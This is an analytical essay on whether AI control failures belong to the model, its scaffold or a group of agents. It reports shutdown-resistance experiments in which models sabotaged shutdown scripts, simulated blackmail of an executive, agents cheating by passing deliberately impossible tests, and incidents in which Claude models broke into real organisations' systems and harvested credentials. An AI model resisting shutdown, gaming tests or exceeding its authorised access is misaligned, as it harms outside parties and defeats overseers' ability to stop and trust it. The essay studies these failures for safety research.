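# Model, scaffold or group of agents: choosing the unit of analysis for AI control failures

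## What are the candidate units, and what is being ascribed to them?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software carries out the actions the model writes, such as opening files, starting programs and sending network requests, and returns the results to the model as text. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and test the security of computer systems. A control failure occurs when an agent acts outside its authorised limits or continues after it should have stopped. Investigators can ascribe the behaviour to the trained model, to the software that runs it, or to several agents that influenced one another. Whichever they choose is their unit of analysis, which they also use to count incidents. The choice affects what an operator repairs and how many failures appear in the record.

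### One task from prompt to stop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The agent's model consists of trained weights, a large file of numbers that stays the same however many people use it. The model takes in text and produces more text, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a programmer's request. The software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions and the programmer's request. The model replies with either a message to the programmer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as read a file. The model cannot read the file itself, so the software reads it, adds the contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt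 back to the model. The next reply may change a line of the program and call for the test again. If the test still fails, the software adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again. One request from the programmer can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

The prompt cannot grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can take in and produce at once. When the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A limit stated only in the early history will apply to later steps only if the shorter version keeps it.

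A run, or instance, is one execution of a model on one task, with its own context and budget. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) treats a run as a series of attempts. An attempt ends the run if it completes the task within the approved limits, results in a safe stop, or has an effect outside those limits. In a safe stop, the run reports that the task is impossible or hands it to a human, then does nothing more. Otherwise, the run continues until it has used up its retry budget, which is the number of attempts it is allowed.

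The software around the model is the scaffold. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists its usual parts: a catalogue of tools, a context manager, a memory that survives between sessions, the loop, a check on whether the task is done, retry logic and safety limits. Only some of these are present in every agent. The loop is one of them, because without it the system answers once and is not an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes in its opening lines that the vocabulary has not settled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves "harness" for the component that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the additions that give the model its tools, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words for the same thing. The difference matters little for control failures, since either component can keep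 an agent going or give it a tool it should not have, so "scaffold" can refer to both.

Anthropic also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and scaffold together. The two can still vary separately. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports on 21 pairings of models with coding scaffolds, in which the same model was used with different scaffolds and the same scaffold with different models. The share of tasks solved ranged from 19% to 45%, and both the model and the scaffold made a substantial difference. These results show that a score for "the model" may depend a good deal on its scaffold, but they concern competence and do not show that scaffolds alter the tendency to break rules.

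Many runs can use the same weights at once. By default, according to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), one instance's actions do not causally affect another's. One edge case is a branch, where someone copies one instance's context into a new instance, which then starts with the original's history. Several runs that do affect one another form a group of agents. Developers often intend this. For example, the scaffolds that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes include tools with which an agent can start sub-agents, wait for them and end them. A group can also form through a channel that nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents the company had meant to isolate left messages for one another in a shared software store before the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data.

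The environment is everything else: the task, the network, any credentials within reach and the barriers that should contain the agent. The line between scaffold and environment is not always sharp. Codex describes the permitted folders and network access in the prompt, and it separately confines the commands that pass through its own command-line tool. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. The same limit may therefore exist as an instruction, a barrier or both. For an added tool with no checks, it is only an instruction.

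Bouke puts the distinction between trying to leave and managing to leave into a formula. For a given attempt in a given context,

e = a × b,

where e is the probability of an escape, a is the probability that the run makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the boundary yield, the probability that such an attempt succeeds because the environment allows it. If a run tries something out of scope on one attempt in ten and the barriers fail half the time, the chance of an escape is 5% per attempt. Halving a or halving b brings it down to 2.5%. The formula looks like a division of responsibility between agent and environment, and Bouke warns against reading it so. What an agent attempts depends on what the environment offers and on which earlier attempts it blocked, while the yield depends on which attempt the agent chose.

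Evidence about a and b is also in different places. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run's outputs and tool calls, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. A blocked attempt appears in the transcript but doesn't change the outcome, so an investigator who looks only at damage will miss it.

### Three kinds of control failure

An agent pursues an unassigned goal when it works towards an end that neither its operator nor its user set. The term should not cover an agent that exceeds its permissions to reach its assigned goal, such as one that hunts for passwords because it cannot finish its exercise without them. Anthropic kept to this distinction in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which examines four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems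 during security tests. It judged the conduct misaligned and serious, but found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

Shutdown resistance is behaviour that prevents or delays an ordered stop, whatever its cause. Philosophers tend to use a stricter definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the problem as designing agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He specifies circumstances because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary between situations. Only something with aims can try to prevent a request. Defining resistance by its effect removes that requirement, so the definition also covers a scaffold that loses the stop command on its way to the model.

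A containment breach is an effect that an agent has outside the systems its operator allowed it to reach. A single breach may be due entirely to a badly configured network. Repeated breaches tend to make people ascribe a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of conditions. But whether breaches count as repeated depends on the unit of analysis. If four runs of the same model each leave their containment once, the model has breached containment four times, but no single run has done so more than once.

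### What "whose failure was it?" runs together

Choosing a unit of analysis involves at least three questions: which part must change for the behaviour to disappear (cause), which part we are describing when we ascribe a goal or resistance (ascription), and what counts as one event (accounting).

Anthropic's handling of its incidents shows that the answers about what caused a failure and what faults the model has can change independently. Because of a misconfiguration, the test machines had a live internet connection, although the prompts said there was none. In July 2026 the company described the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted at the time by the news site Forkast. By September its researchers had gone through the models' written reasoning more thoroughly, rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the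 models' internal activations. They now ascribed to the models both biased reasoning, which favoured the conclusion that the internet was a simulation, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. They also wrote that they believed the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. These findings are consistent, because a missing barrier can be a cause of what happened while "reckless" remains a description of the model.

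A failure seldom has a single cause. In a simulated version of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30%. Changing the model therefore reduced the behaviour in simulation without any repair to the network, though Anthropic is cautious about how far this result applies to real systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this sort of security evaluation as a failure at four levels: the agent finds a way out (technical component), it continues past its intended limits (operational loop), it produces unauthorised effects (conduct), and the episode exposes weak oversight (governance). All four descriptions can be true at once, and a repair at one level may be enough to prevent a recurrence without making the other three false.

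Ascription is harder to settle by experiment, because words such as "goal" and "resistance" come from talk about minds, and it is unclear what in an agent they should apply to. Anthropic ascribed recklessness to particular models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the scaffold as the thing that turns a stateless text generator into a "goal-directed agent", which assigns the goal to the assembled system by definition. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" belong to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. For an agent, that is close to a run plus the text its scaffold has kept. If he is right, two runs of the same weights could have different quasi-desires, and "the model wanted to escape" would be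 imprecise even where the weights explain the escape.

The unit used to count failures can change the measured rate severalfold. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs. That is one incident for every 47,000 runs, or one offending run in 23,500. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. A further incident, discovered later, brought the total to four incidents, seven runs and four models. The gap between counts widens when agents act in groups. Bouke's audit of 22 incidents lists the Hugging Face intrusion as a single row, though about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to a count published by the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research.

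Legal blame is a fourth question, and it falls outside the comparison of units. Courts and regulators assign blame to people and companies under rules about duty and fault.

### Three invented cases

Real incidents come with disputed facts, so it helps to have some cases in which the facts are fixed.

In case A, an agent is working through a list of sums when it receives notice that the next request will start a script that shuts it down. The model's next output edits the script so that it does nothing, and the agent goes on to the remaining sums. The set-up resembles an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, discussed by Thorstad, in which models solving mathematical problems learned partway through that a shutdown was coming. If the unit is the model, the failure is shutdown resistance by the weights that produced the edit, and one would check whether it recurs under other scaffolds.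 If the unit is the scaffold, the failure is a loop that gave the model write access to the shutdown script. If the unit is the group, there is only one run and no group failure to record.

In case B the operator orders an agent to stop, and the model complies, leaving a closing message that the work is unfinished. The scaffold's crash-recovery program finds an unfinished task with no run attached and starts a new run. It supplies the old run's notes but not the stop order, so the work continues. In a related Anthropic incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration prevented it. Bouke gives such attempts a separate probability, which equals the probability of a safe stop only if the scaffold carries out every attempt. Case B counts as obedience, with no failure, if the unit is the model, but as shutdown resistance if the unit is the scaffold,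 and that resistance would persist with any equally obedient model inside. If the unit is the group, the verdict depends on whether the stopped run and its successor, linked by the notes, count as two agents that together defeated the order or as one agent that was interrupted.

In case C, a company has many runs of one model working on separate office tasks, all with access to a shared folder. One run writes a script that copies the folder to whatever address a settings file contains. A second tidies the settings file and fills in the blank address with an example from a manual. A third puts customer records in the folder to sort them, and a fourth sets the folder's scripts to run every night. That night, the script copies the records to a stranger's server. If the unit is the model, there is no failure, since each run's output would pass review on its own. If the unit is the scaffold, there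 is at most a design fault, since every loop ran as its builders intended and only the shared folder connected them. If the unit is the group, there is one containment breach, made up of all four steps.

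## When is resistance or goal pursuit a property of the model itself?

In case A, the agent edited the script that was about to shut it down. If that behavior is a property of the model, the same weights should do something similar elsewhere. A company may run the same weights in a coding tool, a customer-service system and a security test, each with different prompts, tools and loops. If agents resist stop orders in all three, a tendency in the weights explains every case, whereas an explanation by scaffold needs a separate fault in each. The two explanations also call for different repairs. Retraining the model would help in every product, including future ones, while repairing a scaffold helps only where that scaffold runs.

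To test whether a behaviour comes from the model itself, an investigator can change the model's surroundings and see whether the behaviour persists, or put a different model in the same surroundings and see whether it stops. The second test matters because some scenarios produce the same response in almost any model. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), leading models that faced decommissioning in a simulated company blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. Such high rates across several models are evidence about the scenario, or about training methods that developers share, more than about any one model's weights.

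### Palisade's shutdown script

The best-known evidence for a model-level tendency comes from *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), which reports experiments at the AI safety organisation Palisade. In a set-up much like case A, agents worked on simple maths problems and received a shutdown notice partway through. They could finish the set only by altering or disabling the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when its prompt contained no instruction about shutdown.

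The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models, including o3, still sabotaged the script in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included the instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it.

Critics replied that the prompt gave the models conflicting instructions, since a model that allowed the shutdown could not complete its task. Palisade therefore tried four clearer wordings. The mildest told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the strongest added that this took priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell but often did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite being told that it need not finish. Models sabotaged the shutdown more often when the instruction was moved from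 the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The researchers had expected the reverse, because OpenAI trains its models to give those instructions priority, and they had no explanation for the result.

A larger Palisade study followed, with over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when the instruction was given priority over all others.

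Thorstad argues that resistance is not widespread because one model in thirteen accounted for most of the remaining problem. The same fact is a reason to choose the model as the unit of analysis. Given the same task and instruction, GPT-5 complied every time and Grok 4 mostly did not. Unless the developers' own software added something unseen to the prompts, the difference must come from the weights. This supports a claim about the model itself, but only the narrow one that Grok 4 followed this instruction less reliably than GPT-5 in this task.

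### The ambiguity reply

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind responded to Palisade's first results by rebuilding the experiment and running it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version, the agent uses a command to fetch each task, and the third task comes with a warning that the next use of the command will shut the agent down. They counted a run as compliant only if the agent used the command again straight away, so even a brief look through the files counted as non-compliance. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as non-compliance.

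With no advance instruction, Gemini complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the prompt warned that a shutdown message might come and told Gemini to comply. In the remaining runs, Gemini's written reasoning always mentioned a need to complete the main task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A revised prompt put the shutdown above every other instruction and explained that the agent should comply by continuing to use the command. Compliance then reached 100%, and stayed there when the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same wordings produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs.

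In a control experiment, the order to shut down arrived only after the agent had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did, and that the risk was more of accidents than of models following their own agenda. They did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. The final prompt changed both the priority of the instruction and the explanation of how to obey it, so the rise from 84% to 100% can't be credited to the priority alone.

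Palisade Research answered that removing the ambiguity lowers resistance but "often does not eliminate it", as quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. The two results are compatible, since Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's when DeepMind tried them in its own version of the task. A small replication on o4-mini, published by the training organisation BlueDot, found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none with DeepMind's. In Palisade's February 2026 robot version of the test, explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

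Also, even if tests find no failures, a model that many people use may still fail sometimes. With no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3% with none in 100 runs. At 0.3%, a million similar runs would produce about 3,000 failures.

The two groups disagree less about motive than their exchange suggests. In the discussion below Palisade's post, one of its authors wrote that the team had tested a survival drive as a hypothesis and mostly did not find it a good explanation. That leaves a tendency to finish the task as an explanation, and this could equally be a property of the weights. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that the tendency might come from training. Developers reward reasoning models for completing tasks that a program can check, and the models may go on acting as if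 a hidden grader were watching. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that allowing the shutdown earned points. In 100 runs per model with this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. Palisade had found that warning a model it would "never run again" increased resistance in every model it tested. With the commenter's prompt, a similar warning produced at most two cases of resistance in 100 runs. If the commenter is right, training put the tendency into the weights, and the prompt determines what the model treats as its task.

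A critic in the discussion of DeepMind's post objected that a model's obedience to a clear instruction does not show what it would do without one. The model might recognise that staying on helps with almost any goal but give more weight to the instruction. A co-author of the post replied that a model may resist either because shutdown would interrupt its current task or because training has made it preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the first tendency, combined with ordinary instruction-following, fully explained the results, though the results did not rule out the second. The critic saw no real boundary between the two, since a model that reasons further will notice that staying on helps with many other tasks too. A general tendency to self-preservation should appear even when no task is left to protect, but in the control experiment it did not appear in these three models,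 at least in this setting.

### What sensitivity to wording shows

In DeepMind's experiment, the share of runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with a stop went from 93% to 16% to 0% as the context changed. Context here includes the prompt, task, tools and scaffold. The weights were the same throughout, so none of these rates describes the weights alone. The weights determine how the rate varies across contexts, and each experiment measures it in only a few of them. A claim that Gemini resists or allows shutdown is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the context.

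Attributing the result to the prompt would be equally wrong, because under the same instruction Grok 4 resisted in 72% of runs and GPT-5 in none. A model's sensitivity to a one-sentence change in the prompt is itself a property of the model, and a worrying one if operators can't predict which sentence they need.

A single rate for a model depends on which contexts are included and how much each one counts. *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides figures that show how much these choices matter. Its experiment covers seven models, most of them from 2026, and uses a new design rather than replicating Palisade's. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues took recorded sessions of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a request to shut down and recorded what the model did next. The sessions came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work),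 and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The main experiment used 50 sessions from each source, six wordings of the request and ten positions in the session, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models.

In these tests the model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. The researchers also ran a smaller set of benchmark tests without that check. They counted a response as non-compliant if the model refused, postponed the stop or carried on working, even if it sabotaged nothing. The percentages below are therefore not comparable with Palisade's.

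| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
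| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the lowest rate of the seven models with a signature check and the third highest without one. Its average across this sort of task would be 2.3% if nine in ten deployments offered the check, and 11.5% if half did. DeepSeek's rank also changed, from second highest with the check to fifth highest without it.

Some comparisons are more consistent across settings. Qwen has a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in all five columns, which span three kinds of work and three agent interfaces. This consistent difference supports the claim that Qwen is harder to stop than GPT-5.6 Sol in these settings.

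It is less clear why Qwen is harder to stop. Biyani and colleagues also planted unauthorised stop requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files and query results that they read during their tasks. Qwen stopped for none of 32, GPT-5.6 Sol for 12 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 26. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of non-compliant responses described the genuine request as suspicious. Most of those came from Qwen, which seldom used the check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. Qwen's high rate of non-compliance on Terminal-Bench may therefore reflect distrust of inserted text more than reluctance to stop. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain those well. Some of them were little more than clerical errors, in which the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

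### The Irregular tests

Experiments like these show what a model does in front of a researcher, while the misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's incidents showed how several models behaved when they could reach real targets. The tests came from Irregular, a contractor that builds security exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden text. The firm's spokesperson attributed the incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

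This looks like an accidental experiment in which several models were exposed to the same fault. In Bouke's terms, the boundary yield for reaching the internet was close to one because nothing blocked access. Whether a run reached the internet therefore depended mostly on what the agent attempted.

Anthropic's July report describes three models that responded differently when there were signs that their targets were real. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. All four eventually recognised in their written reasoning that the company was real, but none stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading a malicious package to a public software registry would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and uploaded one. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and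 broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Because this was the newest of the three models, Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's September assessment removed most of the support for that pattern. When Anthropic restarted the research model from points in its transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company was a permitted target, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and it stopped only when the evidence was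 unambiguous.

One of these tests separates properties of the model from properties of a particular run. Anthropic showed fresh runs of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier history. These runs were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. The same weights therefore produced different conclusions from the same evidence, so the belief that the internet was a simulation was a property of the original run, where the preceding context had favoured it. One might still attribute to the model a readiness to form such a belief when its task depends on it.

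Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. According to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), Meta said that a configuration error had given one of its models internet access during an Irregular test and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Meta did not name the model or date the test. The news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the internal environment of the company it breached. Irregular maintained that this was neither an escape from a sandbox nor a sophisticated attack. The case shows that another developer's model also attacked a real system when it had internet access, but not whether Muse Spark was more or less likely than Claude to stop on recognising that a target was real.

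Different scenarios weaken the comparison even among the Claude models, because each model had a different reason to think its target was permitted. Opus 4.7 had a target with a misleading name, Mythos 5 found an opening in a document about a company it took to be fictional, and the research model looked for alternatives when it couldn't reach its assigned machine. The runs also took place on different dates, and there is no reason to assume that Anthropic's and Meta's models ran in the same scaffold.

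The samples are also very small. The research model stopped in its only run, and Opus 4.7 stopped in none of its four. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for the chance of stopping is 2.5% to 100% for the research model and 0% to 60% for Opus 4.7. These intervals overlap too much for the incidents alone to show that the models differ.

The list of incidents is also selective, because it includes a run only if the model gained unauthorised access to a real system. It leaves out runs in which the model noticed the open connection and left it alone, which a fair comparison would need to count. The total number of runs that Anthropic reviewed doesn't show how often each model came across a real target and declined to attack it. Irregular's postmortem of 14 August gave no total for the attacks on real systems, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose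 to attack companies* (2026).

### Earning a claim about the model

A claim about the model should name a behaviour and the range of contexts in which it is expected to occur. Researchers then have to vary the prompt, the tools and the scaffold within that range, with enough runs of each combination to distinguish a low rate from zero. They should also report how many prompts they tried and discarded. A long enough search will probably find one wording that produces resistance and another that removes it, and either result will look more typical than it is if readers don't know about the search.

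Researchers need to test other models in the same contexts. If all the models behave alike, the finding may still be true of each, but it gives no reason to single one out. Changing one model's weights while keeping the test fixed gives even more direct evidence. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test not included in that training. At least part of the behaviour therefore comes from the weights, although the company never found a single root cause for it in Mythos 5.

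A model described as resisting shutdown may be trying to finish its task, may doubt the sender of the order, or may misunderstand how to comply. Controls can rule out some of these explanations. For example, DeepMind's control sends the order after the task is done, and *ShutdownMod* uses a signature check. Without such controls, a researcher can claim that the model tends to keep going, but not that it has a goal of doing so.

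By these standards, nobody has yet shown that a current model has a general drive to survive. The idea that Anthropic's research model reliably stops when it recognises a real target did not hold up in the first reruns. The claim that Mythos 5 is unusually reckless has much better support, from a real incident, reruns with altered evidence, and several simulated tasks in which it was more willing than any other model tested to act against outsiders or leave its sandbox. All of those tasks concern security work, and Anthropic says such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, so the claim should be limited to security work. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own models, though METR has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

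## Can retries, memory and the agent loop produce a failure that the model alone would not?

The evidence that Mythos 5 is unusually reckless comes largely from putting different models in the same test. The opposite comparison keeps the weights fixed and changes the scaffold, which is the software around the model. The scaffold determines how many attempts a run gets, whether a request to stop takes effect, whether a finished run starts again, and how much of the history the model still sees. Any of these can change how often an agent fails, even with the same weights.

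### Attempts, endings and the retry budget

Bouke calculates how the number of attempts affects the chance of a failure, using a competing-hazards model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. In this model, several kinds of event can end a run, and the first to happen rules out the others. On each attempt it reaches, a run completes its task with probability s, stops safely with probability g or escapes with probability e. Otherwise it tries again, up to a retry budget of K attempts.

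Let h = s + g + e, the probability that the run ends on a given attempt in any of these ways. If the probabilities never change, the run reaches attempt t with probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), and it escapes on that attempt with e times this probability. Adding up the first K attempts gives

P(escape within K attempts) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The part in square brackets is the probability that the run has ended by attempt K. The fraction e/h is the share of endings that are escapes. As the budget grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the probability of escape approaches e/h but never exceeds it. Where a monitor can stop a run, Bouke adds its probability of doing so to h, which lowers the share of escapes.

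A failure rate therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed. Bouke compares two agents that never stop safely and, on each attempt, are as likely to escape as to finish the task. One has a 1% chance of escaping per attempt and the other has a 10% chance. Within ten attempts, the first escapes in about 9% of runs and the second in about 45%. With no limit on attempts, both would escape in half of their runs.

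The probability e is still a × b, where a is the chance of an out-of-scope attempt and b is the boundary yield. The scaffold supplies or relays the tools, feedback and blocks that influence a, so changing the scaffold can alter a as well as g and K.

A hypothetical agent has e = 0.01, s = 0.02, a budget of K = 50 and a 5% chance of trying to stop on each attempt. If the scaffold carries out every stop, then g = 0.05 and h = 0.08. One in eight endings is an escape, and nearly every run ends within 50 attempts, so the probability of escape is about 12%. If the scaffold ignores every stop, then g = 0 and h = 0.03. One in three endings is now an escape, and the probability of escape rises to about 26%. The model's weights and the chance of escape on each attempt are the same under both scaffolds.

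The table extends the example to other budgets and to a task that the agent cannot complete within its limits (s = 0). The figures are invented and show the percentage of runs that escape.

| Scaffold and task | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out stops, task possible | 7.1 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| Ignores stops, task possible | 8.8 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| Carries out stops, task impossible | 7.7 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
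| Ignores stops, task impossible | 9.6 | 39.5 | 86.6 |

Raising the budget from 50 to 200 attempts adds almost no risk when the scaffold carries out stops, because nearly all runs have ended by attempt 50. If the scaffold ignores stops, the same increase more than doubles the risk on an impossible task. Bouke also solves the formula for the largest budget that keeps the risk within a chosen tolerance. If an operator accepts a 15% risk on the possible task, a scaffold that carries out stops needs no cap, since the risk never passes 12.5%, while one that ignores them needs a cap of 19 attempts.

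An operator who tracked only completed tasks would prefer the faulty scaffold. With 50 attempts, completions rise from about 25% to 52% of runs when the scaffold ignores stops, because some of the runs that would have ended go on to succeed, but escapes rise by the same factor.

These figures assume that the probabilities are the same on the fiftieth attempt as on the first, and that an ignored stop does not affect what the run does next. These assumptions may not hold for real agents.

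### A stop command that did not work

In January 2026, a scaffold kept an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 running after it tried to stop. Anthropic had given the model one of Irregular's security exercises. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. It recognised this and issued the command to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's evaluation harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

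After the first failed abort, the model looked for other permitted routes to its target. It then explored its surroundings and found the open internet connection. Through it, the model reached a machine belonging to an outside organisation, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget, the total amount of text it was allowed.

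In Bouke's notation, q (the probability of trying to stop) was above zero here, while g was zero. A record of outcomes alone would show an agent that kept attacking until its budget ran out, but not its eight attempts to leave.

The model tried to abort this run before it looked beyond its target, so a working abort command would have prevented the break-in. The harness fault and the test environment's open internet connection were therefore both causes of the breach, and fixing either would have prevented it. The two faults were in different organisations' systems, since the harness was Anthropic's own and Irregular had built the test environment.

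Neither fault explains why a model that had already given up then attacked a stranger's machine. It could have repeated the abort command, or done nothing of consequence until its budget ran out. It never questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission. In 87% of its reasoning passages it described its targets as part of the exercise, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the model was "fundamentally confused about what is happening" (*Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*). Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about its other three, largely because the model tried to abort, but it has not yet investigated this one as thoroughly.

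It is also unclear whether the failed command made the later attempts more dangerous. A model that cannot leave an exercise may conclude that the exercise must have a solution after all. Some evidence suggests that search agents can reverse a decision to stop if the run continues. In HopRefusalBench, a test that Bouke cites, agents that kept searching reversed between 20% and 67% of their initially correct refusals.

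### Adding a way out

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, compared agents with and without a working way to stop. They took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests so that no honest solution could pass. One version changed the expected answer in a single test, and the other added a contradictory test, so that a function would have to return, for example, both 4 and 5 for the same input. The agents were told to follow the written specification over the tests, so any pass was a violation, and the cheating rate was the share of tasks passed.

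Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any alteration that the original fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. Agents could read and edit the test files, although their instructions forbade editing them. They could make up to ten submissions, and after each failed one the scaffold showed them which tests had failed.

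The instructions also told agents to stop and explain the problem if they found a flawed test, but the standard loop kept them going for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then changed the scaffold so that agents could flag an error in the task for a human, which ended the run at once. On the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

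Most of GPT-5's cheating disappeared once it had a way to exit, even though its weights were unchanged. But the exit option came with an instruction about when to use it, so the prompt changed along with the loop. Wording alone can have a large effect. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on a separate set of algorithm problems.

Bouke points out a further ambiguity in the result. Either g rose, so that runs ended before the agents would have cheated, or a fell, because an approved exit changed what the agents chose to do. An operator may not care which it was, but a claim about the model depends on it. If only g rose, agents are still as likely to cheat on each attempt, and the cheating would return in full under a scaffold without the exit. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often agents cheat on each attempt, counting only the runs still going at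 that point.

The weak effect on Opus 4.1 shows that an exit helps only if the model uses it. Models differ a good deal in how often they stop when a task is impossible. In FeasiGen, another benchmark in Bouke's review, nine models carried on with between 24% and 74% of tasks that lacked a necessary tool. Training can also affect how often a model stops. Anthropic has training exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these exercises out of the final Mythos 5's training because employees found the model more usable without them, and it now considers the omission a mistake.

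### What another attempt adds

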